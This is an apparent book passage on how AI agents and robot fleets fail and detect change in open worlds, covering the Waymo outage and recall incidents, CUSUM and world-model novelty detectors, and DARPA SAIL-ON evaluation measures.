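An agent's actions also determine what it will see next, so a small error can lead to a larger one. Suppose the delivery robot learned to steer from examples in which it stayed within 30 centimetres of the middle of a corridor. A tyre has since worn down, and the robot's steering corrections are now slightly too weak, so it drifts a centimetre to the left for every metre it travels.

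After 30 metres, the robot is further from the middle than it was in any training example. The network still produces a steering command, but nothing in its training supports it. If the robot steers left, the next picture will be even less familiar. The worn tyre caused only a small error at each step, but the robot may still hit the wall.

Testing an agent one decision at a time can hide this problem. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of taking the agent into unfamiliar states from which it cannot recover. The tests will show 99% success, but on a 100-step task, the agent's chance of staying in familiar states throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

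Balloch explains that an agent with a learned world model collects most of its data in the states its current policy visits. The longer it trains, the more closely the model fits those states at the expense of others. A change that forces the agent off its usual route therefore sends it into states where its model is least accurate.

A wrong model can also keep an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct the model. In Balloch's tests, Dreamer never found the shortcut across lava that had become harmless, probably because every crossing it simulated in training still ended badly, so it had no reason to try a real one.

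### Some actions allow no second attempt

In Balloch's experiment, lava changed from safe to deadly but looked the same. An agent that had crossed it many times predicted another safe crossing and stepped onto it. That step ended the attempt with no reward and gave the agent its first evidence of the change.

An agent in a simulator can start again and take millions of steps to recover, but a physical robot that walked into lava would have had only one attempt. A detector that compares predictions with outcomes could not have prevented this, however sensitive it was, because every prediction was correct until the robot stepped into the lava.

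Only a precaution that the agent takes before it has any evidence can help in such a case, such as prodding the surface or sending something expendable across first. This would slow every crossing, including the thousands on which the lava was safe, so a designer has to decide which actions are dangerous enough to justify the delay.

### Copies of one system fail together

Companies usually run many copies of the same agent. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each has an independent 1% chance of a motor fault on any given day. About ten will break down each day, and the company can employ enough people to collect them.

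Now suppose the motors are perfect, but on 1% of days something happens that the robots' shared software cannot handle. All 1,000 robots fail on those days and none fail on the others, so the average is still ten failures a day. A repair crew that can collect ten robots a day would need more than three months to collect them all.

Shared software can also be an advantage, because one update can correct every copy. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed open-world system should be antifragile, meaning that it should become better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does. A fleet could come close to this if the first failure led to a correction before the other copies met the same situation.

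### The same change affects different strategies differently

A company might instead run several different systems, so that one change is less likely to stop them all. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* tested 30 fixed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 changes to the payoffs, which gives some idea of how much strategies can differ.

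In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Under the original payoffs, they get 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Every pair of strategies played a match of 100 rounds, and the researchers scored each strategy by its share of wins.

Under these rules, a strategy that always defects beats one that always cooperates by 1,000 to 0. One of the changes raised the payoff per round to 15,200 for a lone cooperator and 1,110 for a lone defector. If both strategies play the same moves as before, the cooperator now wins by 1,520,000 to 111,000. The defector loses because the change made the assumption behind its strategy false.

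Across the 20 changes, the average scores of these two simple strategies ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, stayed within a much narrower range, and so did its variants. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, and even an irregular change had little effect if it kept the payoffs in the same order. Most of the changes with the greatest effect altered that order.

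The study found statistically significant shifts for 28 of the 30 strategies. However, the test compared each strategy's average score over all 20 changes with its original score, so a strategy that gained a lot from some changes and lost a lot from others could appear unaffected.

The researchers also tested ten fairly simple agents at two-player Texas hold'em poker, with 1,000 hands for each pairing and five changes to the rules. They measured each agent's final share of the total cash. Making players swap hands before showing their cards changed this share by about 0.09 on average. Limiting players to folding or betting everything after the first three shared cards changed it by about 0.07, and the other three rule changes had smaller effects.

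An agent that chose its moves at random had the highest average robustness. The researchers suggest that an agent with no pattern of play is hard to disrupt by changing the rules. But their robustness score is an agent's average result after a change, and the random agent had also done well under the original rules, when one of the more elaborate agents kept only 24% of the cash against it. Some of the random agent's apparent robustness therefore comes from playing weak opponents.

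In both games, the two players' scores in a match always add up to 1, so the average over all agents is 0.5 both before and after any change. We can see from these scores that new rules change who wins, but we could not detect a change that made every agent fail at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including traffic lights across the city. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions with unlit signals or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

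Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this happened. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars held up traffic while they waited for responses.

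A queue like this can grow quickly. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it has for each car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the operators can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 50, so nobody waits long. If requests rise to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach an operator.

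The cars also depended on a mobile connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. The cars therefore had more reasons to request help when it was harder to reach.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote operators treat each car separately.

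Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights. It had also come through smaller power cuts with the same procedure, which it introduced when its fleet was at an early stage. An assumption about the cars' surroundings seems to have failed, namely that a person would answer promptly. The power cut made that assumption false until the backlog cleared. Each dark light was a rare event that the designers had foreseen, but thousands of these events together produced a novelty for the fleet.

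Waymo paused its service during the outage and told the cars to pull over and park. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This correction came from the developers rather than from the cars adapting by themselves.

### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases in 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

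According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents and recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It began installing corrected software on 16 June and returning to the freeways on 25 June.

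Despite the correction, three more cars entered an active construction closure in November, this time on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (2026) reports that the company also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

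Construction zones were not new to Waymo's cars, which safely pass through them "more than 10,000 times each day", according to a company statement quoted by SFist (2026). The Phoenix closures had also been planned in advance. A particular arrangement of cones may have been unlike anything in the software's training, but if the software recognised a zone and gave priority to another hazard, it perceived the road correctly but made the wrong decision.

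The clusters of five incidents on one day and seven on another suggest that many copies of the software met a situation that all of them handled badly. With so many construction zones, even rare mistakes are almost certain to happen. If the cars handled 10,000 zones a day and made a mistake in one of every 100,000, they would drive into a zone about once every ten days. Independent mistakes at that rate would hardly ever produce five or seven incidents in a single day.

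### What counts as a catastrophe?

Failures after a change vary in severity, though researchers often describe them as catastrophic. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues describe effects ranging from "overt catastrophic failures" to "non-robust behaviours" in which a system takes no account of a new context. The planner at the locked door is at the severe end because it can never complete its task. The delivery robot that keeps using a newly polished floor is at the mild end, since it still makes every delivery but takes about 29 moves when 25 would be enough.

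This range measures how badly an agent does its task, not how much harm it causes. The planner fails completely but hurts nobody, whereas a program that identifies 999 out of 1,000 mushrooms correctly could still kill someone with its one mistake.

Balloch also uses "catastrophic" in the standard term "catastrophic forgetting", which means the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data. For example, the grid agent might learn to use the blue key and lose the ability to use the yellow one. If the yellow key then started working again and the blue one stopped, the agent would have to relearn its original task. This is a serious problem for an agent that moves between environments, but "catastrophic" here does not imply physical or financial harm.

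Papers also warn of catastrophic failures that they have not measured. According to the study of game strategies, a strategy that succeeds in a closed world "may fail catastrophically" when its assumptions break. Particular pairings could change a lot, as the match between the defector and the cooperator illustrates, but the study's results mostly show a change in how the strategies rank. Balloch's deadly lava did cause complete failures, but only in a simulator.

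The robotaxi incidents had physical consequences for the emergency services, though the SFCTA does not say whether anyone was hurt as a result. Waymo's recall report describes an increased risk of collisions in construction zones but lists no collision among the 13 cases. Axios warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block streets during an earthquake, flood or fire, a prediction that is reasonable after the power cut.

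Stopping is often the safest thing for a self-driving car to do when it is uncertain, and a stationary car scores well on any measure that counts only the crashes it causes. During the power cut, the stopped cars caused problems for people outside them, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. A performance measure would include those problems only if its designer had thought to count them.

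## How can an agent tell that its world has changed?

An agent can detect a change in its world only by comparing what it observes with what its internal model predicts, because it cannot look up the rules of its environment. It then has to judge whether the mismatch is too large, or has lasted too long, to be chance.

It is hard for an agent to tell that its world has changed when a single event looks the same before and after the change. The delivery robot slipped on 10% of its moves before the cleaners changed the polish and on 30% afterwards, but each slip looks the same. An agent that reacts to every surprise will keep reporting changes that never happened, while one that waits for overwhelming evidence may crash before it detects a real change.

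### HYDRA's monitors

The planning architecture HYDRA can use three monitors to detect changes. The simplest one looks for unknown objects. In PogoStick, the Minecraft-based crafting task, the game labels every object, so the monitor only has to check each label against a list. In Science Birds, the version of Angry Birds, a classifier has to recognise 13 types of object by their colours, and the monitor reports a possible novelty when the classifier's confidence is below 65%. The monitor misses a new object if the classifier confidently mistakes it for a familiar one, as happened when the classifier took a new orange bird for a red one.

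The plan inconsistency monitor looks for changes in how things behave. HYDRA simulates its plan in its internal model, carries the plan out, and compares the two sequences of states. The inconsistency score, C, is an average of the distances between them:

C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × dᵢ

Here n is the number of steps, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and the observed state after step i, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has loaded a weight onto the cart in CartPole++, so that it moves less than the plan predicts. With a discount factor of 0.9 and only the cart's position to compare, three steps might look like this:

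| Step | Predicted position | Observed position | Distance | Weight | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.044 |

The weighted distances add up to 0.077, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.026. Mohan and colleagues discount later steps because small sensor and rounding errors build up over a trajectory and would otherwise dominate the score.

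HYDRA ignores any score below a threshold, which the designer sets by hand after looking at scores from ordinary episodes. The threshold is 0.009 in CartPole++, 10 in Science Birds and 2 in PogoStick. The thresholds differ so much partly because the scores measure different things. The CartPole++ score is a distance between positions and angles. The Science Birds score is 50 for each pig that survives or dies contrary to the plan, plus the difference between the predicted and actual height of each bird's flight. The PogoStick score is mainly the difference between the number of objects the agent expected and the number it found.

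The accuracy of the model also affects how large a mismatch must be to suggest novelty. CartPole++ has few moving parts and HYDRA's model describes them well, so even a small mismatch is suspicious. The Science Birds model is much less accurate, so its threshold has to allow for errors unrelated to novelty. In the PogoStick model, a felled tree always yields the maximum number of logs. The real number is random, so the agent will sometimes get fewer logs than predicted even when the world has not changed.

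The third monitor, reward divergence, measures the absolute difference between the predicted and actual reward for a shot. Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network to make the predictions, using about 15,000 examples from ordinary Science Birds levels. The monitor can detect changes that the planning model doesn't represent, but it responds weakly to changes that hardly affect the score. A reward can also arrive too late to be a useful warning, for instance if a robot gets its first bad reward when it falls down the stairs.

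To combine the monitors in Science Birds, HYDRA declares a novelty if it detects an unknown object, or if plan inconsistency or reward divergence exceeds its threshold for more than three episodes in a row. If a score exceeds its threshold by chance in 10% of ordinary episodes, and the episodes are independent, four in a row will happen about once in 11,000 episodes, so false alarms are rare. But if a change raises that 10% to 50%, the agent will need 30 episodes on average to see four in a row, because a single episode below the threshold resets the count. A rule that kept a running total would discard less of the evidence.

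### The CUSUM algorithm

Statisticians have studied such rules since factories began to monitor product quality. One of the earliest, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a limit and ignores everything before it. This is useless for the delivery robot, because either every slip would set off the alarm or none would.

The cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence over time. After each move, the robot updates its score:

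new score = max(0, old score + ln(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest move's outcome if the floor has changed, and p₀ is its probability if it hasn't. A slip has probability 0.3 on the new polish and 0.1 on the old, so it adds ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10, to the score. A clean move has probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, so it subtracts about 0.25. If the score starts at zero and the robot's next six moves are clean, slip, clean, clean, slip, slip, the score goes 0, 1.10, 0.85, 0.60, 1.69, 2.79.

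On average, the score falls by about 0.12 per move on the old polish, so it stays close to zero, and rises by about 0.15 per move on the new polish. The robot raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

These are the same odds that the robot with two hypotheses used, but the CUSUM score never falls below zero. So, unlike in the robot's case, a long run of normal behaviour does not count against a later change.

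Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out how to choose the threshold. If the robot can accept one false alarm in 1,000 moves on average, it can set the threshold to ln(1,000), which is about 6.9. False alarms will then come no more often than that. The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise per move after the change:

6.9 / 0.154 ≈ 45 moves

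The 0.154 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two slip rates, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Threshold | False alarms at most once in | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 100 moves | 30 moves |
| 6.9 | 1,000 moves | 45 moves |
| 9.2 | 10,000 moves | 60 moves |
| 13.8 | 1,000,000 moves | 90 moves |

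So each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 15 moves to the detection delay. This is worthwhile for a robot that makes 1,000 moves a day. Doubling its delay from 45 moves to 90 cuts its false alarms from as many as one a day to one in nearly three years. The longer delay would be less worthwhile for a robot that could fall down a stairwell on its fiftieth slippery move.

Xie and colleagues report a proof that, when false alarms must be very rare, no detector can have a shorter delay than about this ratio. Any detector will therefore take a long time to detect a small change. If the slip rate rose from 10% to only 12%, the KL divergence would be about 0.002, and the robot would need around 3,300 moves to detect the change at the same rate of false alarms.

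### When nobody knows what the change will look like

CUSUM requires the distributions from both before and after the change. The robot can measure its old slip rate, but the designer supplied the new rate of 30%, and nobody supplies that number for a true novelty.

An error in the assumed slip rate of 30% may not matter. If the actual rate rises to 50%, the score climbs faster than it would at 30% and reaches 6.9 in about 16 moves. But if the rate rises only to 15%, the score still falls on average, because the clean moves subtract more than the slips add. The break-even point is about 19%, and below it only an unlucky run of slips sets off the alarm. If the cleaners switch to a polish on which the robot never slips, the score stays at zero, although the robot would benefit from knowing about the change.

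A generalised likelihood ratio test deals with this by trying every possible new rate. For each moment when the change might have happened, the robot finds the slip rate that best fits its moves since then and computes the score for that rate. It keeps the highest of these scores. If it has slipped on 10 of its last 20 moves, the best-fitting rate for those moves is 50% and the score is about 10.2. A hundred moves without a slip have a best-fitting rate of zero and a score of about 10.5, so the test also detects the improvement. A mixture test is similar but takes a weighted average over the possible rates instead of using the best one.

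Because the test tries many explanations, a high score is more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold generally has to be higher to keep the same rate of false alarms. The robot also generally has to store its past moves and search them again after each new move, instead of just updating one number, so practical versions look back only over a limited window.

*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) uses a test that does not require the old rate. The test splits the data since the last alarm at every possible point, compares the averages on the two sides, and raises an alarm when the largest difference, adjusted for the amount of data on each side, passes a threshold. If the test misses a change, the data before the next change comes from a mixture of two worlds, which makes that next change harder to detect.

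All these tests can still detect changes only in the quantities they measure. The generalised test covers every slip rate from 0% to 100%, but if the robot records only slips and clean moves, it cannot tell from them that the corridor has filled with smoke. Other tests compare a block of recent observations with blocks from normal operation, without assuming a particular form for either. They can detect a wider range of changes, but someone must choose what goes into an observation.

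### Detectors built on learned world models

Nobody can write down the probability of the next image from a robot's camera. An agent with a learned world model, such as Dreamer, can approximate it with predictions, which should get worse if the world changes. Recent detectors differ mostly in which prediction error they measure and how they decide that it is too large.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a trained DreamerV3 agent predicts its next observations and rewards, then compares them with what happened. It reports a change when either prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one check in 370 would pass that limit by chance. A robot that checked one of the errors ten times a second would then have a false alarm every 37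 seconds on average, so the rule relies on the errors passing the limit much less often than that.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) combines DreamerV3 with CUSUM. The detector monitors the world model's training loss for predicting what happens next. This loss changes even in a stable world, because the agent is still learning, so a fixed threshold would give false alarms. The detector therefore standardises each value using the average and standard deviation of the previous 100 or so. It subtracts a slack of 0.5, adds the result to a running score, and raises the alarm when the score passes 8. If the loss jumped to 4.5 standard deviations above normal and stayed there, each reading would add 4, and the third would set off the alarm.

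Yang tested this on a simulated two-legged walker by doubling gravity. In three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, or about 2 to 10 readings, since the detector takes one every 100 frames. There were no false alarms before the change. But a baseline that follows the agent's slow learning will also follow a slow change in the world, so a motor that loses a little power each week might never trigger the alarm. A sudden change with a small effect on the loss could also go undetected, since after about 10,000 frames the baseline would contain only readings from the new world.

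Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object to hand-set thresholds on principle. To choose a good one, a designer needs some idea of how large the changes will be, and a novelty is supposed to be something that nobody foresaw. Their detector instead compares the world model with itself. The model normally works out the current state from two sources, its memory of what has happened so far and the current image. The detector also asks what the model would believe with only the memory, with only the image, and with neither. It expects the following to hold:

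KL(both, memory only) ≤ KL(both, neither) − KL(both, image only)

The left side is the surprise, or how far the image moves the model from what its memory predicted. The right side is how much closer the image alone brings the model to its full belief than no information would. Suppose that in normal operation the surprise is 0.5, and the distance to the full belief is 8 with no information and 3 with the image alone. The right side is then 8 − 3 = 5, so the inequality holds. Then lava appears where the model has never seen any. The memory's prediction is wrong, so the surprise rises to 6. The image alone now leaves the model at a distance of 7 from its full belief, so the right side falls to 8 − 7 = 1. The inequality fails, and the agent reports a novelty.

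The researchers tested this detector on grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. They compared it with RIQN, an older method that applies CUSUM to the errors of several prediction networks and needs tuning for each environment. The new detector's false positive rate was 1% or lower in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots.

Detection speed depended on the change. The new detector responded almost at once when the cars in a road-crossing game became invisible, but it took about 53 steps to detect that a boxer had only one arm. RIQN was often faster on the simulated robots, perhaps because it raised alarms so readily. When the researchers changed the damping in a four-legged robot, no method's scores separated the changed world from the normal one much better than chance.

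A detector that relies on a world model can also mistake an unfamiliar part of an unchanged world for a change, as happened with the underwater vehicle at the vent. In one test, an agent had learned to cross a grid only from left to right, and the detector reported a novelty when the agent first saw the back of the door. The real novelty was a goal that had stopped working, and the detector's accuracy was only 49%. Accuracy rose to 91% after the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the grid.

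### Setting a threshold from normal runs

A designer can derive an alarm threshold from examples of normal operation. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does this with 19 successful runs of each task. It records the highest anomaly score in each run and uses the highest of those 19 scores as the threshold. If the next normal run is like the other 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. This method, called conformal calibration, needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

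Conformal calibration does need the new run to resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the method to a two-armed robot, acknowledges that its data violates the formal assumption and that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, may set off the alarm. This is because the method measures how much a run differs from a narrow set of calibration examples, and a new background adds to that difference.

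*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) also starts from a set of normal runs but computes two scores. One measures whether the robot's estimated physical properties have moved from their usual values, and is meant to detect changes in properties that the model represents. The other is meant mainly to detect changes that the model does not represent. It divides the prediction error by the model's estimate of that error, so that a bad prediction counts for less where the model's estimated uncertainty was high.

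An agent may not need a learned world model to detect that its world has changed. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of an episode's observations and a measure of their similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests, this matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. Many of the changes in those tests evidently affect simple averages.

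*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine types of disturbance in a simulated moon lander. Several were very good at detecting corrupted observations and sudden switches from one pattern of behaviour to another. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of the lander's actions remained difficult to detect. Each delayed observation looks ordinary on its own, so a detector has to relate it to earlier actions to find the delay.

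### What a false alarm rate means in use

The false alarm rates of these detectors are hard to compare because a rate of 1% can be per step, per episode or per hour. A robot that makes ten decisions a second, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each one, will raise 360 false alarms an hour on average. If the chance were 1% per hour-long run, it would average one false alarm every 100 hours. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting false alarms per hour of operation.

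It also recommends measuring precision, the share of alarms that are real, with changes occurring as often as they actually do. Suppose a change occurs in one run out of 1,000, and a detector catches every change but gives a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. In 1,000 runs there will be one real alarm and about 50 false ones, so only about 2% of the alarms will be real. In a laboratory test where half the runs contain a change, the same detector's precision would be about 95%.

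Whether an alarm helps or harms an agent depends on what the agent does next. When Yang's agent detects a change, it discards most of its stored experience to learn the new dynamics from fresh data. This helped a great deal after gravity doubled. When gravity was only 1.5 times as strong, an agent that kept its old data recovered to a score of about 900, while one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. The change was real in both cases, but in the second the old experience was still useful. An agent that responded to false alarms in this way would discard useful data when there were no new dynamics to learn.

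### Changes that the agent's own behaviour hides

Every detector described so far waits for evidence, which sometimes never arrives. If no action could reveal a change, as with an imperceptible novelty, the agent needs another sensor. But the agent could easily observe some other changes if it behaved differently.

An agent can miss a change that its usual behavior never exposes, as with the lava in NovGrid. At first, stepping onto the lava ends the attempt, so the agent learns a route around it. Then the lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut to the goal, but it looks the same as before. The agent keeps to its old route, where every prediction is correct and every reward is what it expected, so measures of plan inconsistency and reward divergence would both stay at zero. Dreamer got stuck this way in Balloch's tests.

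The delivery robot can get into the same position. Once it has noticed the slippery polish, it takes the carpet, where it never slips. If the cleaners then go back to the old polish, the robot will not find out, and it will use 25 moves on every delivery when 22 would be enough.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if, under the agent's current policy, every sequence of observations is exactly as probable with the change as without it. In CUSUM, p₁ and p₀ are then always equal, so each observation adds ln(1) = 0 and the score never changes. Waiting longer or lowering the threshold will not help, because the data contains no information about the change.

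Like the weaker push in CartPole, a dormant change may start to matter only when the agent gets a new task. Nguyen and Huynh give the example of a robot with a weakened joint that it hardly uses in its current work.

One approach is to test the robot before the next job is known. The agent sends a short pulse to one motor at a time and compares the response with predictions for a healthy motor and a weakened one. It then updates its belief about which motor, if any, is faulty, and chooses the next test by how much information it expects to gain relative to the resources the test requires.

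The researchers tried this on six simulated robots and compared it with seven other ways of choosing tests. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, randomly chosen tests found 8.5% of the faults and the new method found 75%. On a simulated humanoid, the new method found only 16.5%, and the best alternative found 24%. On a swimming robot, even random tests found 99%. In a separate comparison, the new method found about 20% of the faults when it had two opportunities to test and 48% when it had four.

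These agents already knew that at most one motor had changed, that the change would be a loss of strength, and roughly what a weak motor looks like. Tests for weak motors will not reveal other kinds of change, such as lava becoming safe. To look for an unforeseen change, an agent has to try things without knowing what it is looking for.

### The price of checking

An agent can run some of its checks for change on a schedule. *DARLING* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent that interrupts its normal behaviour at set intervals to gather data for its change detectors. It has separate detectors for the rewards and for the outcomes of its actions in each state. Tracking each state is manageable in a small grid, but a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same state twice.

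*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) analyses a simpler problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. It shows that an alarm is late only if the agent had too few observations of the option that changed or the detector failed despite having enough. Forced exploration addresses the shortage of observations, and the analysis counts the reward lost to it separately from the reward lost to the delay.

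We can estimate both the wasted moves and the detection delay for the robot on the carpet. While the polish is still slippery, a test delivery over it takes about 29 moves, four more than the 25 it would otherwise take. To detect a fall in the slip rate from 30% to 10% with a threshold of 6.9, the robot needs about 59 moves on the polish, or three test deliveries. If it tests the polish on one delivery in ten, it wastes an average of 0.4 moves per delivery and takes about 30 deliveries to detect the improvement. If it tests on every second delivery, it detects the improvement after about six deliveries but wastes an average of two moves per delivery until then. The better schedule depends on how often the cleaners change the polish, which the robot may not know.

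Here a failed test wastes only four moves, but a failed test of lava can destroy the agent. Suppose that a shortcut across the lava would save 5 steps per attempt and the agent has 1,000 attempts left, so a successful test would save 5,000 steps. In a simulator, stepping onto deadly lava might waste one attempt of 20 steps, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the lava has become safe is above 0.4%. For a physical robot whose loss would be as bad as wasting 100,000 steps, that chance would have to be above 95%.

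An agent that has learned from experience to avoid lava has no good way to estimate the chance that the lava has become safe, because it has collected no evidence since it began staying away. Occasionally trying forbidden actions would eventually reveal any lava that had become safe, but a robot that followed the same policy would also occasionally drive off a loading dock.

If the agent has nothing expendable to send across the lava first, it can watch other agents, as Balloch and colleagues suggest. If one of them walks across and reaches the goal, the observer learns about the change without taking the risk.

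## How well do agents detect change in controlled tests?

In a simulator, researchers know exactly when the environment changed, so they can measure how often an agent detects the change and how long it takes. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme ran three major evaluations of this kind.

In the trials that Holder and colleagues describe, an agent that has already learned the ordinary version of a task starts with a series of ordinary episodes. The evaluators then change something without announcing it, and the change stays in place until the trial ends. The agent has to report the change as soon as it can and keep performing the task. A baseline agent, which is good at the ordinary task but can't detect or adapt to novelty, goes through the same trial. The drop in its score shows how much the change harms an agent that doesn't adapt.

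The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, who proposed measures for such trials in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (2022), also reset the agent after each trial so that it cannot use what it learned about a change in an earlier one.

### Why the evaluators hid the changes

SAIL-ON kept its designers and evaluators apart so that the designers would not anticipate the changes. *OpenMIND*, a presentation by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues from one of the design teams, reports that the evaluators released a very small set of example changes and tested the agents on others.

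*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, compares a detector's results on changes its designers knew about with its results on hidden changes designed by an outside team. The designers trained the detector to find unfamiliar things in images from a Minecraft-like game, and used the known changes to set its threshold so that 95% of its alarms were correct. On the hidden changes, only 85% were correct, and the share of ordinary episodes that set off a false alarm rose from 19% to about 30%. The detector also caught more of the hidden changes than of the known ones (85% against 67%), so the designers' own test had overestimated how reliable its alarms would be and underestimated how many changes it would catch.

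The secrecy makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify the results. For example, *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on an agent that plays Monopoly. The agent's designers knew the general classes of change and that each came in easy, medium and hard versions, but they did not know which specific changes their agent had faced. Reviewers therefore cannot tell whether a high score reflects a capable agent or an easy set of changes. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider the separation essential.

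### How the evaluators scored the agents

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- The share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a change after it happens and never before.
- The detection delay, which is the average number of changed episodes that pass before the agent reports the change. It covers only the correctly detected trials.
- The share of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.

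Two ratios measure how well the agent performs afterwards. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline agent's score before it:

NRP = agent after / baseline before

Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined score after the change:

PTI = agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 0.9 of its games before the change and 0.2 after it, while the agent under test wins 0.6 after it. The tested agent's NRP is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and its PTI is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. An agent that did no better than the baseline after the change would have an NRP of 0.22 and a PTI of 0.5.

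Each ratio can mislead on its own. If a change makes the task easier, NRP can exceed 1 without any adaptation. If the baseline agent's score falls to zero, an agent that wins one game in a hundred gets a perfect PTI of 1. The formulas also differ between papers. Pinto and colleagues divide by the sum of the two scores to calculate NRP, which would turn the 0.67 in the example into 0.4.

They also explain why the usual measures of a classifier, such as accuracy, do not suit these trials. In one of their Angry Birds tests, an agent correctly detected 54% of the changes and never raised a false alarm, but its accuracy over all levels was only 14% because it missed the other changes and took about 53 levels to notice the ones it found. In another test, an agent was 93% accurate even though it raised a false alarm in 16% of trials.

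Random alarms can also raise the share of correctly detected trials. Each Angry Birds trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. Suppose an agent ignores the game and has a 2% chance of raising an alarm after each level. It has a 74% chance of getting through 15 ordinary levels without an alarm, and then an 87% chance of raising at least one during the next 100. It would therefore be credited with detecting about 64% of the changes. Musliner and colleagues saw this effect when they removed a partly random detector from their own Angry Birds agent. Its false alarms fell, but so did its share of correctly detected trials. A detection score therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the detection delay.

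### HYDRA's results

The published results for SAIL-ON agents date mostly from 2021 to 2025 and concern planners and game-playing programs. Later work, such as *When Successful Strategies Fail* from September 2026, covers language-model agents.

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA, their planning architecture, on publicly available changes. For the recovery experiments, they picked changes they expected HYDRA to detect and handle, so the results show what it can do in favourable conditions.

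HYDRA's detection varied greatly with the type of change. In Science Birds, the Angry Birds clone, its monitor for unknown objects missed only the orange bird. Mohan and colleagues scored the reward monitor by the chance that it would rate a random shot from a changed level as more surprising than one from an ordinary level, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitor scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, about 0.86 when a new character turned objects into pigs or healed the pigs, and 0.76 for an area that killed any bird. It scored below 0.55 for a new type of block, the orange bird, an object that teleported birds, a blue bird that split into five, and a storm that pushed birds in flight.

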